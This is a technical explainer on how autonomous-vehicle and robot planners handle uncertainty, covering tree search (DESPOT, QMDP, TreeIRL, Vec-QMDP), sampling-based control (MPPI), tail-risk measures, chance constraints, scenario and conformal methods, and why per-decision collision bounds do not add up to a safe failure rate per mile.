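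DESPOT (determinized sparse partially observable tree) limits the tree in another way. Before searching, it draws K scenarios, each of which fixes a starting state and all later random outcomes, so a sequence of actions has only one possible result in each scenario. The tree keeps every possible action but only the observations that occur in at least one scenario (*A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response*, 2020). *Social Navigation Planning Based on People's Awareness of Robots* (2018) gives the tree's size as on the order of Aᴴ × K nodes for A actions and H steps. With three actions, five steps and 500 scenarios, that is about 120,000 nodes, compared with 24 million for the full tree in the example above.

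*DESPOT* (2016) notes that the reduced tree approaches the full one as K, the number of sampled scenarios, grows. With a small K, the search can settle on a plan that works only in the sampled scenarios, so the method penalises complicated plans. *CAR-DESPOT* (2023) describes how the search builds the reduced tree piece by piece, starting with the most promising parts, so that it can return an answer whenever time runs out.

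### The QMDP shortcut

QMDP makes the problem much easier by assuming that all uncertainty disappears after the first action. The planner draws K scenarios, solves each one as if everything in it were known, and averages the results:

Q(b, a) ≈ (1/K) Σₖ [R(sₖ, a) + γVₖ(sₖ′)]

Here b is the belief, sₖ is the starting state in scenario k, sₖ′ is the state after action a, and Vₖ is the best return a driver could get from sₖ′ if they knew how scenario k would unfold.

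This gives up the value of gathering information. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the pedestrian at the junction is about to cross, in which case turning causes a collision. Without discounting, turning now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −192. If creeping forward reveals whether the pedestrian is about to cross, the car can turn when the way is clear and otherwise give up the gap for a reward of 0, so creeping is worth −1 + 0.8 × 10 = 7. Waiting behind the van reveals nothing, so the car then has to give up the gap and ends with −0.5.

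QMDP gives waiting a value of −0.5 + 0.8 × 10 = 7.5 because it assumes that the pedestrian's intention will be known a second later, whatever the car does. Waiting therefore scores higher than creeping. If the view has not changed after that second, the calculation gives the same result, so the car keeps waiting, even though it could get the information it needs by moving a metre.

### TreeIRL on public roads

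The self-driving company Motional has tested a planner based on Monte Carlo tree search in real traffic. In *TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) report what they believe is the first demonstration of such a planner on public roads. Their main obstacle was time, because the planner had to run at least ten times a second on a single processor thread.

The car follows the centre of its lane, and the search decides only how it speeds up and slows down. The search plans up to eight seconds ahead, choosing one of five values for the rate of change of acceleration at each half-second step. Rewards penalise collisions, harsh movements, driving too slowly and getting too close to the vehicle in front. A neural network can guide which actions the selection formula favours first, but using the network throughout took about 912 milliseconds per search on a laptop. With equal initial preferences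 and a simple car-following rule for the rollouts, 400 iterations took about 10 milliseconds.

TreeIRL extracts 100 promising trajectories from the search tree rather than simply executing the best action. A neural network trained on 1,360 hours of expert driving then picks the most human-like trajectory. This step uses inverse reinforcement learning (the IRL in the name), which infers from recorded driving what human drivers seem to be aiming for.

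The team compared it with three other planners: the same tree search without the network; DriveIRL, an earlier planner that scores a fixed set of trajectories; and DriveIRL-Safe, which first filters out trajectories that look unsafe. The simulations replayed difficult moments from earlier drives. On the road, a safety driver took over whenever the car's behaviour seemed unsafe.

| Planner | Front collisions per simulation | Road miles | Miles per safety takeover | Takeovers (calculated) |
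|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search alone | 0.04 | 115.8 | 7.68 | 15 |
| DriveIRL | 0.05 | 64.3 | 1.43 | 45 |
| DriveIRL-Safe | 0.03 | 87.9 | 6.76 | 13 |
| TreeIRL | 0.03 | 268.4 | 17.89 | 15 |

The paper's headline figure of 500-odd miles is the total for all four planners, and TreeIRL drove half of that distance. Tomov and colleagues report that TreeIRL was close to two orders of magnitude safer on the road than DriveIRL. That holds for takeovers to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead, where TreeIRL had none and DriveIRL had one every 2.57 miles. Across all safety takeovers, the improvement is about 12-fold.

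When the team re-simulated the takeovers, it found that a substantial number would not have led to a collision even without the driver's intervention. TreeIRL had no takeovers for vehicles cutting in, but by the 3/n rule this shows with 95% confidence only that such takeovers occur less than once in about 90 miles. The results are good evidence that a tree search can run fast enough in a real car and drive more acceptably than three alternatives, but the test covered far too few miles to draw any conclusions about injuries.

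This tree search uses only the most likely forecast for each road user, so despite its name it doesn't sample uncertainty about other people. Given that forecast, every action has one certain outcome, and the 400 iterations explore different actions for the car in a single future. If the forecaster gives an oncoming car a 70% chance of going straight on and a 30% chance of something else, the tree includes only the straight-on path. Tomov and colleagues suggest averaging rewards over several forecasts as a next step. The search by Peridis and colleagues also leaves out uncertainty about other drivers, since it assumes that neighbouring vehicles keep a constant speed. It divides the collision penalty by the number of steps until the collision, on the grounds that later collisions are less likely to happen in practice.

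### Vec-QMDP and its 64 scenarios

*Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) samples what other road users might do and still plans within milliseconds. It draws 64 scenarios from QCNet's forecasts, and in each scenario every other road user follows one fixed trajectory. The car chooses among nine manoeuvres (three paths, each with three sideways shifts) and can choose again every two seconds, up to eight seconds ahead.

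QMDP makes this fast because the 64 scenarios are independent after the first action. The planner divides them among eight processor threads, each using instructions that apply one operation to eight numbers at once, so eight scenarios advance together. It needs no graphics processor. The planner built its trees 227 to 1,073 times faster than Hi-Drive, an earlier planner that works through its tree serially, with the largest gains in dense traffic.

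The tests used nuPlan, a simulator built on recorded driving. Vec-QMDP reached its best scores with 14 milliseconds of planning, or 65 milliseconds including the time for QCNet's forecasts, against 503 milliseconds for Hi-Drive. On 1,118 ordinary scenes with replayed traffic, Vec-QMDP scored 94.4 out of 100 for driving overall, and Hi-Drive scored 93.2. For avoiding at-fault collisions, Vec-QMDP scored 99.4, compared with 98.7 for HyP-DESPOT, which searches the belief tree without the QMDP shortcut. At 15 seconds per scene, these tests amount to less than five hours of driving. They ran on a server processor, and Jin and colleagues expect the kind of chip used in cars to be about 2.2 times slower.

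Ignoring the value of information did not hurt the scores, but nuPlan gives the planner the exact positions and speeds of nearby road users, so it is a poor test of whether a car will creep forward to see round a van. Jin and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and tried adding a reward for reducing uncertainty. On RockSample, a standard puzzle in which a robot must inspect rocks before deciding which to collect, this version scored 16.8 against 13.4 for DESPOT and was 157 times faster. This suggests that the planner can recover part of the loss, at least when the designer knows which information is worth rewarding.

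The paper also describes a search over more than 10,000 futures and credits the planner's speed with helping it handle unlikely, high-risk events such as aggressive cut-ins. These futures are simulated branches that all come from the same 64 sampled scenarios of what other people do. Building the tree faster lets the car try more responses to those scenarios but doesn't add new scenarios. If a cut-in has a 1% probability, there is a 53% chance that none of the 64 scenarios includes it.

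### Why a search misses rare dangers

The same calculation applies to any planner that samples futures at their natural frequency. If the pedestrian steps out in one future in 1,000, the chance that 500 independent simulations all miss it is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. In a search tree, the chance of missing it is higher for each action, because the actions share the simulations. If 350 of the 500 try turning, the chance that all 350 miss it is about 70%. The chance is higher still in deeper branches, which get fewer simulations.

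Choosing the action with the highest average adds a bias. When an action's danger turns up in the samples, its average drops and the search moves on, running more simulations of actions that still have high averages because their danger happened not to turn up. Among several equally dangerous manoeuvres, the planner will tend to pick one whose danger it has not sampled.

Even with perfect sampling, averaging dilutes rare harm. With the rewards in the table, a one in 1,000 chance of a collision lowers the value of turning from 10 to about 9, so the car still turns. The calculation is correct because the rewards make a completed turn worth a 0.1% risk of hitting someone. The collision penalty would have to exceed about 10,000 for the car not to turn.

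Raising the penalty makes the decision depend heavily on luck. With a penalty of 100,000, the true value of turning is about −90. If all 500 simulations in a search try turning, 61% of searches find no collision and estimate the value at 10. A search that finds one collision estimates about −190. A waiting car that runs ten independent searches a second needs only one favourable estimate to start moving, and the chance that all ten are unfavourable is less than one in 10,000. A later search may then find a collision and make the car brake halfway through the turn.

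### Sampling dangerous futures more often

One remedy is importance sampling inside the tree. The planner could make the pedestrian step out in 10% of simulations instead of 0.1%, and give each of those simulations a weight of 0.001/0.1, or 0.01, when averaging. The remaining simulations get a weight of 0.999/0.9, or 1.11. The estimate is still right on average, and the pedestrian now steps out in about 50 of the 500 simulations. The relative standard error of the estimated collision probability falls from 141% to 13%.

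Vec-QMDP does something similar, but only after the tree search has chosen a sequence of manoeuvres and the planner is working out the exact trajectory. The planner picks out road users whose forecast paths cross the car's, samples their hazardous intentions more often, and corrects for the oversampling with weights. A rare danger can therefore change how the car carries out a manoeuvre, such as how early it slows, but not which manoeuvre the tree search selected. To save time, the planner also tests each candidate trajectory against only the eight scenarios on the same thread. Even if oversampling raised a danger to 10% of scenarios, there would be a 43% chance that none of the eight included it.

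The planner has to identify which futures to oversample, and it can only oversample those that the forecaster gives some probability. The weights make the estimate of the average more accurate but don't change the average itself, so rare bad outcomes still count for little in it.

### Tail risk

To deal with dilution, a planner can pay attention to the worst outcomes instead of the average one. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. For a random cost X it can be calculated as

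CVaR_α(X) = min over w of { w + E[max(X − w, 0)]/α }

where the best w is the threshold at which the worst fraction α begins. If 50 of 1,000 simulations cost 100 and the others cost nothing, the average cost is 5. The worst 10% are 100 simulations, half of which cost 100, so the CVaR at 10% is 50. At α = 1 the CVaR is the ordinary average. Some papers number the levels the other way round and write 0.9 for the worst 10%.

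CVaR is the average cost of the worst fraction α of outcomes. If a collision has a probability below α and all other outcomes have zero cost, CVaR equals the ordinary average cost multiplied by 1/α. At the 10% level, a one in 1,000 collision counts ten times as much as in the ordinary average, which may still not be enough. A level of 0.1% would count the collision at its full cost, but 500 simulations contain on average only half an outcome from that tail. If no simulation contains the collision, the estimated CVaR is zero at every level. CVaR gives rare collisions more weight, while importance sampling makes them appear more often in the simulations, and a planner can combine the two by computing CVaR from weighted samples.

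Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, build CVaR into the selection formula. Their search, CVaR-MCTS, sets a limit on the CVaR of the total cost and scores each action as

average reward + exploration bonus − λ × (estimated CVaR + uncertainty margin − remaining risk budget)

The penalty weight λ rises when the estimated CVaR exceeds the budget and falls when the estimate is below it. The uncertainty margin raises the estimated risk of actions that the search has rarely tried. A second version, W-MCTS, adds another margin for errors in the dynamics model.

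They tested CVaR-MCTS and W-MCTS in a grid with hazardous squares and in four simple traffic simulations, where a crash has the maximum cost of 1 for a step. At the simulated intersection, the CVaR of the cost at the 10% level was 0.72 for ordinary tree search, 0.33 for CVaR-MCTS and 0.27 for W-MCTS. The two risk-averse versions also earned higher rewards. The improvement is large, but ordinary tree search performed badly, and the remaining risk would still be unacceptable for any road vehicle.

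### What the guarantees assume

"PAC" stands for probably approximately correct. The theorem for CVaR-MCTS states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true CVaR exceeds its limit by no more than ε. It requires costs between 0 and 1 per step and an estimated CVaR that is already within the limit. It also requires enough visits to every internal node of the tree. With α as the worst fraction and a single kind of cost, the number is

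N ≥ 4 ln(2/δ) / (α²ε²)

Estimating the worst 10% of outcomes with 95% confidence and an error of 0.1 requires about 148,000 visits per node, and the worst 1% requires 100 times as many. By comparison, TreeIRL runs 400 iterations for the whole tree.

The proof assumes that the simulations through a node are independent draws from one distribution. They are not in a tree search, because earlier results change the choices made further down the tree. More importantly, the theorem does not cover model error, because its "true" CVaR is defined under the simulated dynamics.

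W-MCTS is meant to cover part of that gap. Its guarantee holds if the true dynamics lie within a certain Wasserstein distance of the model. This distance measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The allowed distance is ε₀/√N, where N is the number of visits to the state during the search and ε₀ is a constant that the designer must supply. The safety margin is the allowed distance divided by α. To keep the model-error term in the failure probability below 5%, ε₀ has to be about 1.36. With α = 0.1, the margin after 400 visits is then 0.68 on a cost scale from 0 to 1, which is so large that almost no action would pass.

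The margin shrinks with more simulated visits, but these add no new information about the road. A shrinking margin is justified when N counts the real observations of that state used to learn the model, rather than simulated visits.

One step in the proof for W-MCTS is also wrong. It bounds the sampling error of the estimated CVaR as if every simulation contributed to the estimate, when only those in the tail do. A counterexample is a cost that is 1 with 5% probability and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 simulations, the error in the estimated CVaR at the 10% level exceeds the stated margin about 9% of the time, whereas the proof says this should happen at most two times in a million. The method may still work well in practice, but a safety claim should not rely on the probability in the theorem.

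Using CVaR in a POMDP also requires choosing where to apply it. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) applies it at every step to the beliefs the vehicle might hold next. In the paper's illustration, a next belief with a 1% probability determines an action's score, even though an ordinary search might rarely sample it. However, the error bound contains a factor of 1/α for every step, so at α = 0.1 it grows about tenfold with each additional planning step.

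In the later paper *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, Pariente and Indelman (2026) observe that this approach still averages over uncertainty about where things are now. If a car is 95% sure the road is clear, the 5% chance that it isn't may add only a little to the average cost. They apply CVaR to the immediate cost across the current belief and average over the future in the usual way. Existing planners then need only a new cost calculation, and the factor 1/α enters the bound once instead of at every step.

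This guarantee holds only if the particles cover every region to which the exact belief gives probability, without extreme weights. The distribution of costs across the particles must also differ from the exact one by less than α at every point (one percentage point for the worst 1%). The exact belief is what perfect Bayesian updating would produce from the planner's own motion and sensor models, so the bound does not cover errors in those models.

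## Choosing a trajectory by weighted samples and limiting its collision risk

A tree search picks from a short list of actions, such as turning, creeping or waiting. But steering and braking vary continuously, and a planner has only milliseconds to find a good combination. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) simulates how the vehicle would move under hundreds or thousands of random variations on the current plan. It then averages the variations, giving more weight to the better ones.

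### Path integral control step by step

MPPI starts each cycle with a sequence of commands for the next few seconds, usually left over from the previous cycle. It then goes through five steps:

1. Perturb: make K copies of the plan and add random noise to every command in each copy.
2. Simulate: run each copy through a model of the vehicle to get K trajectories.
3. Score: add up each trajectory's penalties for collisions, leaving the lane, harsh movements and slow progress to get its cost S.
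4. Average: give each copy a weight based on its cost, and replace the plan with the weighted average of the copies.
5. Act: carry out the first command, shift the rest forward by one step, and start again.

The weight of copy k is

wₖ = exp(−(Sₖ − S_min)/λ) / Σⱼ exp(−(Sⱼ − S_min)/λ)

where λ is the temperature. Subtracting the lowest cost, S_min, leaves the weights unchanged and avoids rounding problems.

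Suppose a car is passing a stopped van on its right, and MPPI simulates four variations of the plan, the last of which clips the van.

| First steering command | Cost | Weight at temperature 1 | Weight at temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° left | 12 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 3° left | 10 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| 4° left | 11 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 2° right | 30 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

The new command is 3.1° left at temperature 1 and 2.5° left at temperature 10. As the temperature approaches zero, the controller follows the lowest-cost copy. At a very high temperature, it averages all the copies with almost equal weights, including the one that hits the van.

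The method needs no derivatives, so the cost function can jump, for example when a wheel touches the kerb. The copies are independent, so a graphics processor can simulate them all at once.

The average of several safe plans can still be unsafe. Palladino, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *OA-MPPI* that if one trajectory passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, their average can go straight through it. Their drone therefore simulates the averaged plan before using it. If that plan collides, or if every sampled trajectory does, the drone hovers at the last position it had found safe.

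A separate safety filter can make a large difference. The controller in *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) drives a palm-sized car by sampling 1,024 command sequences nearly 60 times a second. Its filter uses reachable sets, which contain the states a vehicle could end up in. In a series of runs with disturbances, the car finished the race in 504 of 540 runs with the filter and 44 of 540 without it. All 44 finishes without the filter were at the lowest speed, with the strongest penalty for leaving the centre of the track.

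The noise must also be large enough to produce the manoeuvre the vehicle needs. In a test in *MP-MPPI* (2026), a drone flying at 10 m/s suddenly detects a wall 5 m ahead. With plain MPPI, the drone hits the wall because the noise is too small, but adding some ready-made manoeuvres to the random samples produces a trajectory that avoids it.

### Tests on a model truck and a drone

*Uncertainty Guided Exploratory Trajectory Optimization for Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control* (2026) tests three controllers on a one-fifth-scale truck crossing a cluttered area without a map. Each controller used 512 samples, updated ten times a second and had five trials. Plain MPPI got stuck in all five, at a point where every small change to the plan looked worse than staying put. A version with more frequent large perturbations reached the goal every time, in 14.1 seconds on average. The paper's method,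 which develops several different plans before averaging, also succeeded every time and took 13.3 seconds.

In *Geometric Model Predictive Path Integral for Agile UAV Control*, Pochobradský, Procházka and colleagues (2025) flew a drone through a course of seven pylons. Every 10 milliseconds, the drone's controller simulates 768 trajectories of 30 steps each and checks them against the latest depth-camera image. Adding random noise to the trajectories helps the drone find a way round obstacles but makes it harder to follow a path precisely, so 32 of them come from a conventional tracking controller with varied settings. On one demanding course in simulation, leaving out those 32 raised the typical position error from 0.84 m to 2.41 m.

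The team made 42 real flights at up to 10 m/s, 26 of them along a straight reference line through one arrangement of pylons. In those 26 flights, the drone stayed at least 18 cm from every pylon. This is impressive control for a small onboard computer, but 26 collision-free flights past stationary pylons are compatible with a collision probability of up to 11% per flight.

Full-size vehicles can use far more samples. The off-road planner in *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (Baxter, Epureanu and colleagues, 2026) makes up to 80 decisions a second on a laptop's graphics processor, simulating 204,288 random command sequences for each. It follows the best sequence instead of averaging them, which is equivalent to a temperature of zero. In 9,900 simulated and 48 physical trials, it had fewer rollovers than a planner with a simpler vehicle model.

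Drawing more samples doesn't correct an inaccurate vehicle model. *High-Speed Forward and Reverse Tractor-Trailer Driving with Learned Vehicle Dynamics* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares MPPI in simulation using two models of the same tractor and trailer. One model used equations for tyre forces with an assumed road friction, and the other was a neural network trained on simulated driving. With the network, the vehicle completed the track more often in seven of eight reversing tests, and the hitch angle stayed smaller at every speed.

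### The collision probability of one trajectory

In these experiments, each sample is an action the vehicle could take. The samples don't represent uncertainty about other people, so the share that collide is not a collision probability. To estimate that probability for a candidate trajectory, the planner needs a second set of samples, made up of N complete futures drawn from its belief and forecasts. The Monte Carlo estimate is the share of these futures in which the trajectory leads to a collision at any time.

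The planner can use the same N futures for all candidates, but it still has to compare every candidate with every future. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* saves time by estimating the risk separately at each moment. The planner simulates 400 trajectories of 40 steps, 20 times a second. For each step, it scatters 20,000 random points over the area that the trajectories cover. At each point, it calculates the probability that at least one pedestrian is there and weights that by the probability that the robot covers the point. It then averages the results. This takes about 320 million point evaluations per cycle, which the desktop graphics processor used in the paper can handle. The points do not follow anyone from one step to the next, so they give the risk only at individual moments.

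Neither calculation includes people who are missing from the belief, such as a pedestrian completely hidden by the van. Palladino and colleagues treat this case without probabilities. Their planner finds the edges behind which someone could be hiding and puts a keep-out region around them that grows with time:

radius after t seconds = safety distance + assumed speed × t

Their drone samples 500 trajectories about 8.5 times a second and penalises those that enter the region. In simulation, it avoided a previously hidden object that plain MPPI hit. In one real flight around a wall, the detour increased the flight time from 2.5 to 4.2 seconds. The real flights had no moving obstacles, and the assumed speed was at most 0.4 m/s, less than a third of walking pace. At a realistic pedestrian speed, the region would grow much faster and might block a narrow street.

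### Risk at one instant and over the whole trajectory

Suppose a planner divides a four-second left turn into 40 steps and finds a collision in 10 of 1,000 sampled futures. The risk over the whole trajectory is 1%, but the risk at each step depends on when the collisions happen.

| | Highest risk at one instant | Sum over all steps | Risk over the whole trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 collisions last for the same five steps | 1% | 5% | 1% |
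| Each of the 10 collisions lasts for one step, all at different times | 0.1% | 1% | 1% |

A planner that limits the risk at each instant to 0.5% would reject the first trajectory and accept the second, although both have the same total risk.

Many planners put an upper limit on the total collision risk by adding up the risks at each step. By Boole's inequality, the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities, so the sum is a valid upper limit if the individual probabilities are correct. But it counts a collision again at every step it lasts. In the first row, dividing the turn into 400 steps instead of 40 would raise the sum from 5% to about 50% without changing the real risk.

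Another approach treats the steps as independent and multiplies the probabilities of getting through each one without a collision. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (de Groot, Ferranti and colleagues, 2023) notes that the resulting estimate of collision risk approaches 100% as the steps get shorter, whatever the real risk. The exact calculation multiplies the probability of getting through each step given that the car got through all the earlier ones.

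Overestimating collision risk can make a planner too cautious. According to *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes* (2025), limits based on Boole's inequality may suit driving near pedestrians, but they make overtaking less successful in racing. In a crowd, a planner that overestimates risk may find no acceptable trajectory and stop.

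Checking for collisions only at separate instants can also underestimate risk. A car at 15 m/s moves 1.5 m in a tenth of a second, so its corner can clip a bollard between two steps. *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling* (2020) calls this corner-cutting and notes that a method can be too lax in this way while also being too conservative when it sums risks. Palladino and colleagues check the straight line between successive positions, which is enough for stationary obstacles.

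### Chance constraints

A chance constraint puts an upper limit ε on the collision probability:

minimise the expected cost, subject to P(collision at any time during the plan) ≤ ε

An MPPI planner can reject every candidate trajectory whose estimated collision risk exceeds the limit and add a risk penalty to the cost of the rest. The planner in *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* (2025) does both. It had no collisions in a test with a real robot among walking people, but it limits the risk at each step, and the paper leaves limiting the risk over the whole plan to future work.

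Because the planner estimates risk from samples, it sometimes accepts trajectories whose true risk exceeds the limit. With 1,000 sampled futures and a limit of 1%, a trajectory with a true risk of 1.5% has about a 12% chance of passing by producing 10 collisions or fewer. To be 95% confident that a trajectory chosen in advance has a risk below 1%, the planner can accept it only if it collides in four futures or fewer. *CC-VPSTO* (2024) includes this kind of confidence level in its constraint.

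Low limits are much harder to apply. If the limit is one in 100,000, a trajectory that just meets it produces no collision in 1,000 sampled futures about 99% of the time. A trajectory with ten times that risk produces none about 90% of the time, so the planner usually can't tell the two apart. Importance sampling can help, but *Safe Start* (Lam and Meesena, 2026) describes a "curse of circularity", in which good importance sampling must suit the solution being judged, but the optimiser hasn't found that solution yet.

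Adjusting the sampling at every step of the optimisation does not fully solve this. The estimated risk can change by orders of magnitude between similar solutions, so the optimiser either moves very slowly or overshoots. Lam and Meesena show that starting from a solution whose risk is already low avoids the problem. For a car, this might mean starting from a plan to brake and gradually making it less cautious. Their examples, however, are financial portfolios and image-style classification problems.

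### When the predicted risk is wrong

A chance constraint is only as good as the probabilities behind it. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* tests this by deliberately distorting the planner's uncertainty. A simulated robot crosses a 40 m corridor full of pedestrians, and the planner's predicted risk for the next twentieth of a second is compared with what happens. A time step counts as a collision if the robot comes within 0.8 m of a pedestrian, measured between their centres. These are the results for the most crowded corridor, with the risk and collision figures averaged over successful runs:

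| Forecasts of pedestrians | Robot's own position | Average predicted risk | Time steps in collision | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | Overconfident | 0.09% | 4.8% | 88% |
| Overconfident | Underconfident | 0.04% | 5.3% | 47% |
| Underconfident | Overconfident | 1.59% | 4.1% | 95% |
| Underconfident | Underconfident | 0.76% | 4.8% | 67% |

With overconfident forecasts, collisions were more than 50 times as frequent as predicted. The average prediction was also too low in the other two rows and in every combination at the two lower crowd densities.

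The last two rows show that adding uncertainty can make a planner less cautious. With more uncertainty about the robot's own position as well as the pedestrians' movements, the predicted risk halved, the robot sped up and fewer runs succeeded. The paper attributes this to probability dilution, in which greater uncertainty spreads the probability over a wider area and so lowers the predicted risk. Suppose a pedestrian's most likely position is the middle of a car's 2 m wide path. If the standard deviation of that position is 1 m, the probability that the pedestrian is in the path is 68%. If it is 10 m, the probability is only 8%, because most of the distribution lies outside the path.

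The paper is inconsistent about the limit it used. Its constraint allows a 5% risk at each instant, but its rejection rule, as printed, rejects only trajectories with a risk above 95%. This doesn't affect the comparison of predicted and observed risk, but it makes the results weaker evidence of how well a 5% limit works. The paper cites several earlier studies that found far fewer collisions than the limit allowed, so the error can go in either direction.

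### The scenario approach

Instead of choosing a trajectory and then testing it, a planner can use the sampled futures to construct one. In the scenario approach, it draws N futures and finds the cheapest trajectory that avoids a collision in all of them. This trajectory fits those particular futures, so the absence of collisions among them is weaker evidence than a clean result on fresh samples. For a convex problem with d decision variables, a sufficient number of futures is about

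N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

With probability at least 1 − β over the sampled futures, the resulting trajectory then has at most probability ε of colliding in a new future drawn from the same distribution.

In a convex problem with d variables, at most d of the sampled futures determine the solution, and removing any of the others would leave the trajectory unchanged. More variables let the planner fit the sample more closely, so it needs more futures to justify the same limit on collision risk.

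If the plan consists of ten steering and ten acceleration commands, d is 20. A limit of 1% with 95% confidence then requires about 4,600 futures. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% increases the total to only about 6,800, because β appears inside a logarithm. Lowering the limit to one in a million at 95% confidence requires about 46 million futures.

The guarantee has three main assumptions:

- The futures are independent draws from the distribution that the car will actually face.
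- The cost and every constraint are convex, which for the constraints means that any mixture of two allowed plans is also allowed.
- At least one plan satisfies all the constraints.

A car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but not through the middle. This is why averaging can fail in MPPI, and also why collision avoidance breaks the convexity assumption. A planner can work around the broken assumption by first choosing a side and then approximating each obstacle with a straight boundary.

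de Groot and colleagues use a version of the theory that does not require a convex problem. It counts how many futures hold the final trajectory in place, and the guarantee gets weaker as that number rises. The standard way to count them is to solve the problem again for each future, which is too slow for driving. Their planner identifies them during the optimisation, assuming that each iteration of the solver is convex. It limits the risk from all pedestrians over the whole plan and takes on the order of 10 milliseconds, compared with about a second for earlier methods that did this. In their tests, it also reached its goal faster than planners that limit the risk at each step.

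The first assumption is the hardest to meet because the planner samples possible futures from a forecaster. de Groot and colleagues state that the guarantee then applies to the estimated distribution. If the forecaster never predicts that a pedestrian will turn back halfway across the road, the trajectory can meet the risk limit without accounting for that possibility.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses recorded outcomes instead of sampled ones, so it does not need the forecaster's probabilities to be correct. To build a region that should contain a pedestrian's path with a miss rate of at most α:

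1. Collect n past cases that the forecaster did not train on.
2. For each case, record the largest distance between the forecast and the actual path at any time during the forecast.
3. Sort these errors and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Draw a region with this radius around every point of the new forecast.

With 99 past cases and a miss rate of 5%, the radius is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 1.8 m, there should be at least a 95% chance that the pedestrian stays within 1.8 m of the predicted position throughout the forecast. A car that stays outside this region, with allowance for its own size and the pedestrian's, has at most a 5% chance of hitting that pedestrian.

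The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the past cases and the new one are equally likely to have occurred in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 errors. The chance that it is the largest is 1/(n + 1), so no finite radius taken from the recorded errors can guarantee a lower miss rate. This gives the minimum number of cases:

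n ≥ 1/α − 1

Guaranteeing a 5% miss rate requires at least 19 cases, and guaranteeing a miss rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999. With fewer cases, the only region that satisfies the guarantee is the entire space, so the car has no free space to drive through.

Even with 999,999 cases, the radius is the largest error in the collection, so a single tracking fault could produce a region that covers the whole street. The one-in-a-million miss rate is also an average over all the collections the developers might have gathered. Any one collection of this size has about a 37% chance of giving a true miss rate above one in a million. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about three million cases, as many as the zero-failure bound requires.

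The miss rate is also an average over pedestrians. If 2% of pedestrians step into the road, a region that contains 95% of all paths could contain 96% of the paths of those who stay on the pavement but only 46% of the paths of those who step out.

Exchangeability is hard to maintain on the road. Recordings from another city may not be exchangeable with the situations the car encounters, and ten overlapping clips of one pedestrian are not ten separate cases. The car's own driving can also break the assumption. If developers record how pedestrians react to a cautious car and then use the resulting regions to drive more boldly, people may react differently.

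### From one decision to a mile

Suppose the planner checks its chosen trajectory against 1,000 newly sampled futures and finds no collision. The zero-failure bound then puts the collision risk under the planner's own model at no more than about 0.3%. The samples have to be new because the planner tends to choose trajectories whose risk the earlier samples underestimated.

At 30 mph, a mile takes 120 seconds, so a planner that makes ten decisions a second makes 1,200 decisions a mile. Adding up 1,200 bounds of 0.3% gives 3.6 collisions a mile, which says nothing useful about safety. To support a rate of one fatal collision per 100 million miles in this way, the planner would need a much lower bound for each decision:

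10⁻⁸ per mile ÷ 1,200 decisions per mile ≈ 8.3 × 10⁻¹² per decision

3 ÷ (8.3 × 10⁻¹²) ≈ 360 billion clean samples per decision

Baxter and colleagues' planner simulates about 21 million trajectories a second on a desktop graphics processor. At that speed, 360 billion samples would take 4.8 hours, but the next decision is due in a tenth of a second. Their simulation also includes only one vehicle on rough ground, with no traffic.

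The requirement is higher still, because each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong and their sum is valid only if they all hold. *CC-VPSTO* notes that splitting a constraint into parts also means splitting the allowed chance of error. For all 1,200 bounds in a mile to hold together with 95% confidence, each decision would need about 1.2 trillion collision-free samples.

This calculation greatly overstates the risk, partly because the plans overlap. If each plan covers eight seconds, 80 plans include the same moment, so the sum can include one possible collision 80 times. Counting only 15 consecutive plans per mile would reduce the requirement from 360 billion to 4.5 billion samples per plan, but that count is valid only if the car follows every plan to the end.

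The sum also ignores replanning. Replanning usually lowers the risk, because the car can brake when a pedestrian steps out, but not always. A car that starts to turn, changes its plan and stops in the junction follows a path that none of its earlier risk estimates covered.

The planner could avoid both problems by adding up, at each decision, only the probability of a collision in the tenth of a second before the next decision. If its model were correct, the average of this sum would equal the expected number of collisions. But there would still be 1,200 terms a mile, and even on an empty road, 1,000 collision-free samples would give each term an upper bound of 0.3%. Bounding every term separately would still take 360 billion samples.

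Even a planner with enough computing power to draw all 360 billion samples would still draw them from its own belief and forecasts. If, once every ten million miles, the car kills someone its sensors missed, those deaths alone amount to ten per 100 million miles, ten times the target rate. None of the sampled futures would include that person, so the planner could check 360 billion samples before each of these crashes and find no collisions.

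## How errors combine from sensor to failure rate

Each stage between the sensors and the steering wheel uses the output of the stage before it, so errors can grow from one stage to the next. Two errors that would do little harm separately can also combine into a dangerous one.

In the left turn, one "looking away" report leaves a 6.7% probability that the pedestrian behind the van is about to cross. Treating ten reports of the same glance as independent lowers it to 0.9 in a million. Suppose a pedestrian who is about to cross has a 50% chance of walking into the car's path during the turn and being hit, and one who isn't has a 1% chance, perhaps because they turn round to catch a bus. A forecaster whose training data contains few such cases may leave out that 1% chance.

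| Belief about the pedestrian | Forecast | Collision risk the planner computes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Complete | 4.3% |
| Too narrow | Complete | 1.0% |
| Correct | Omits the sudden turn | 3.3% |
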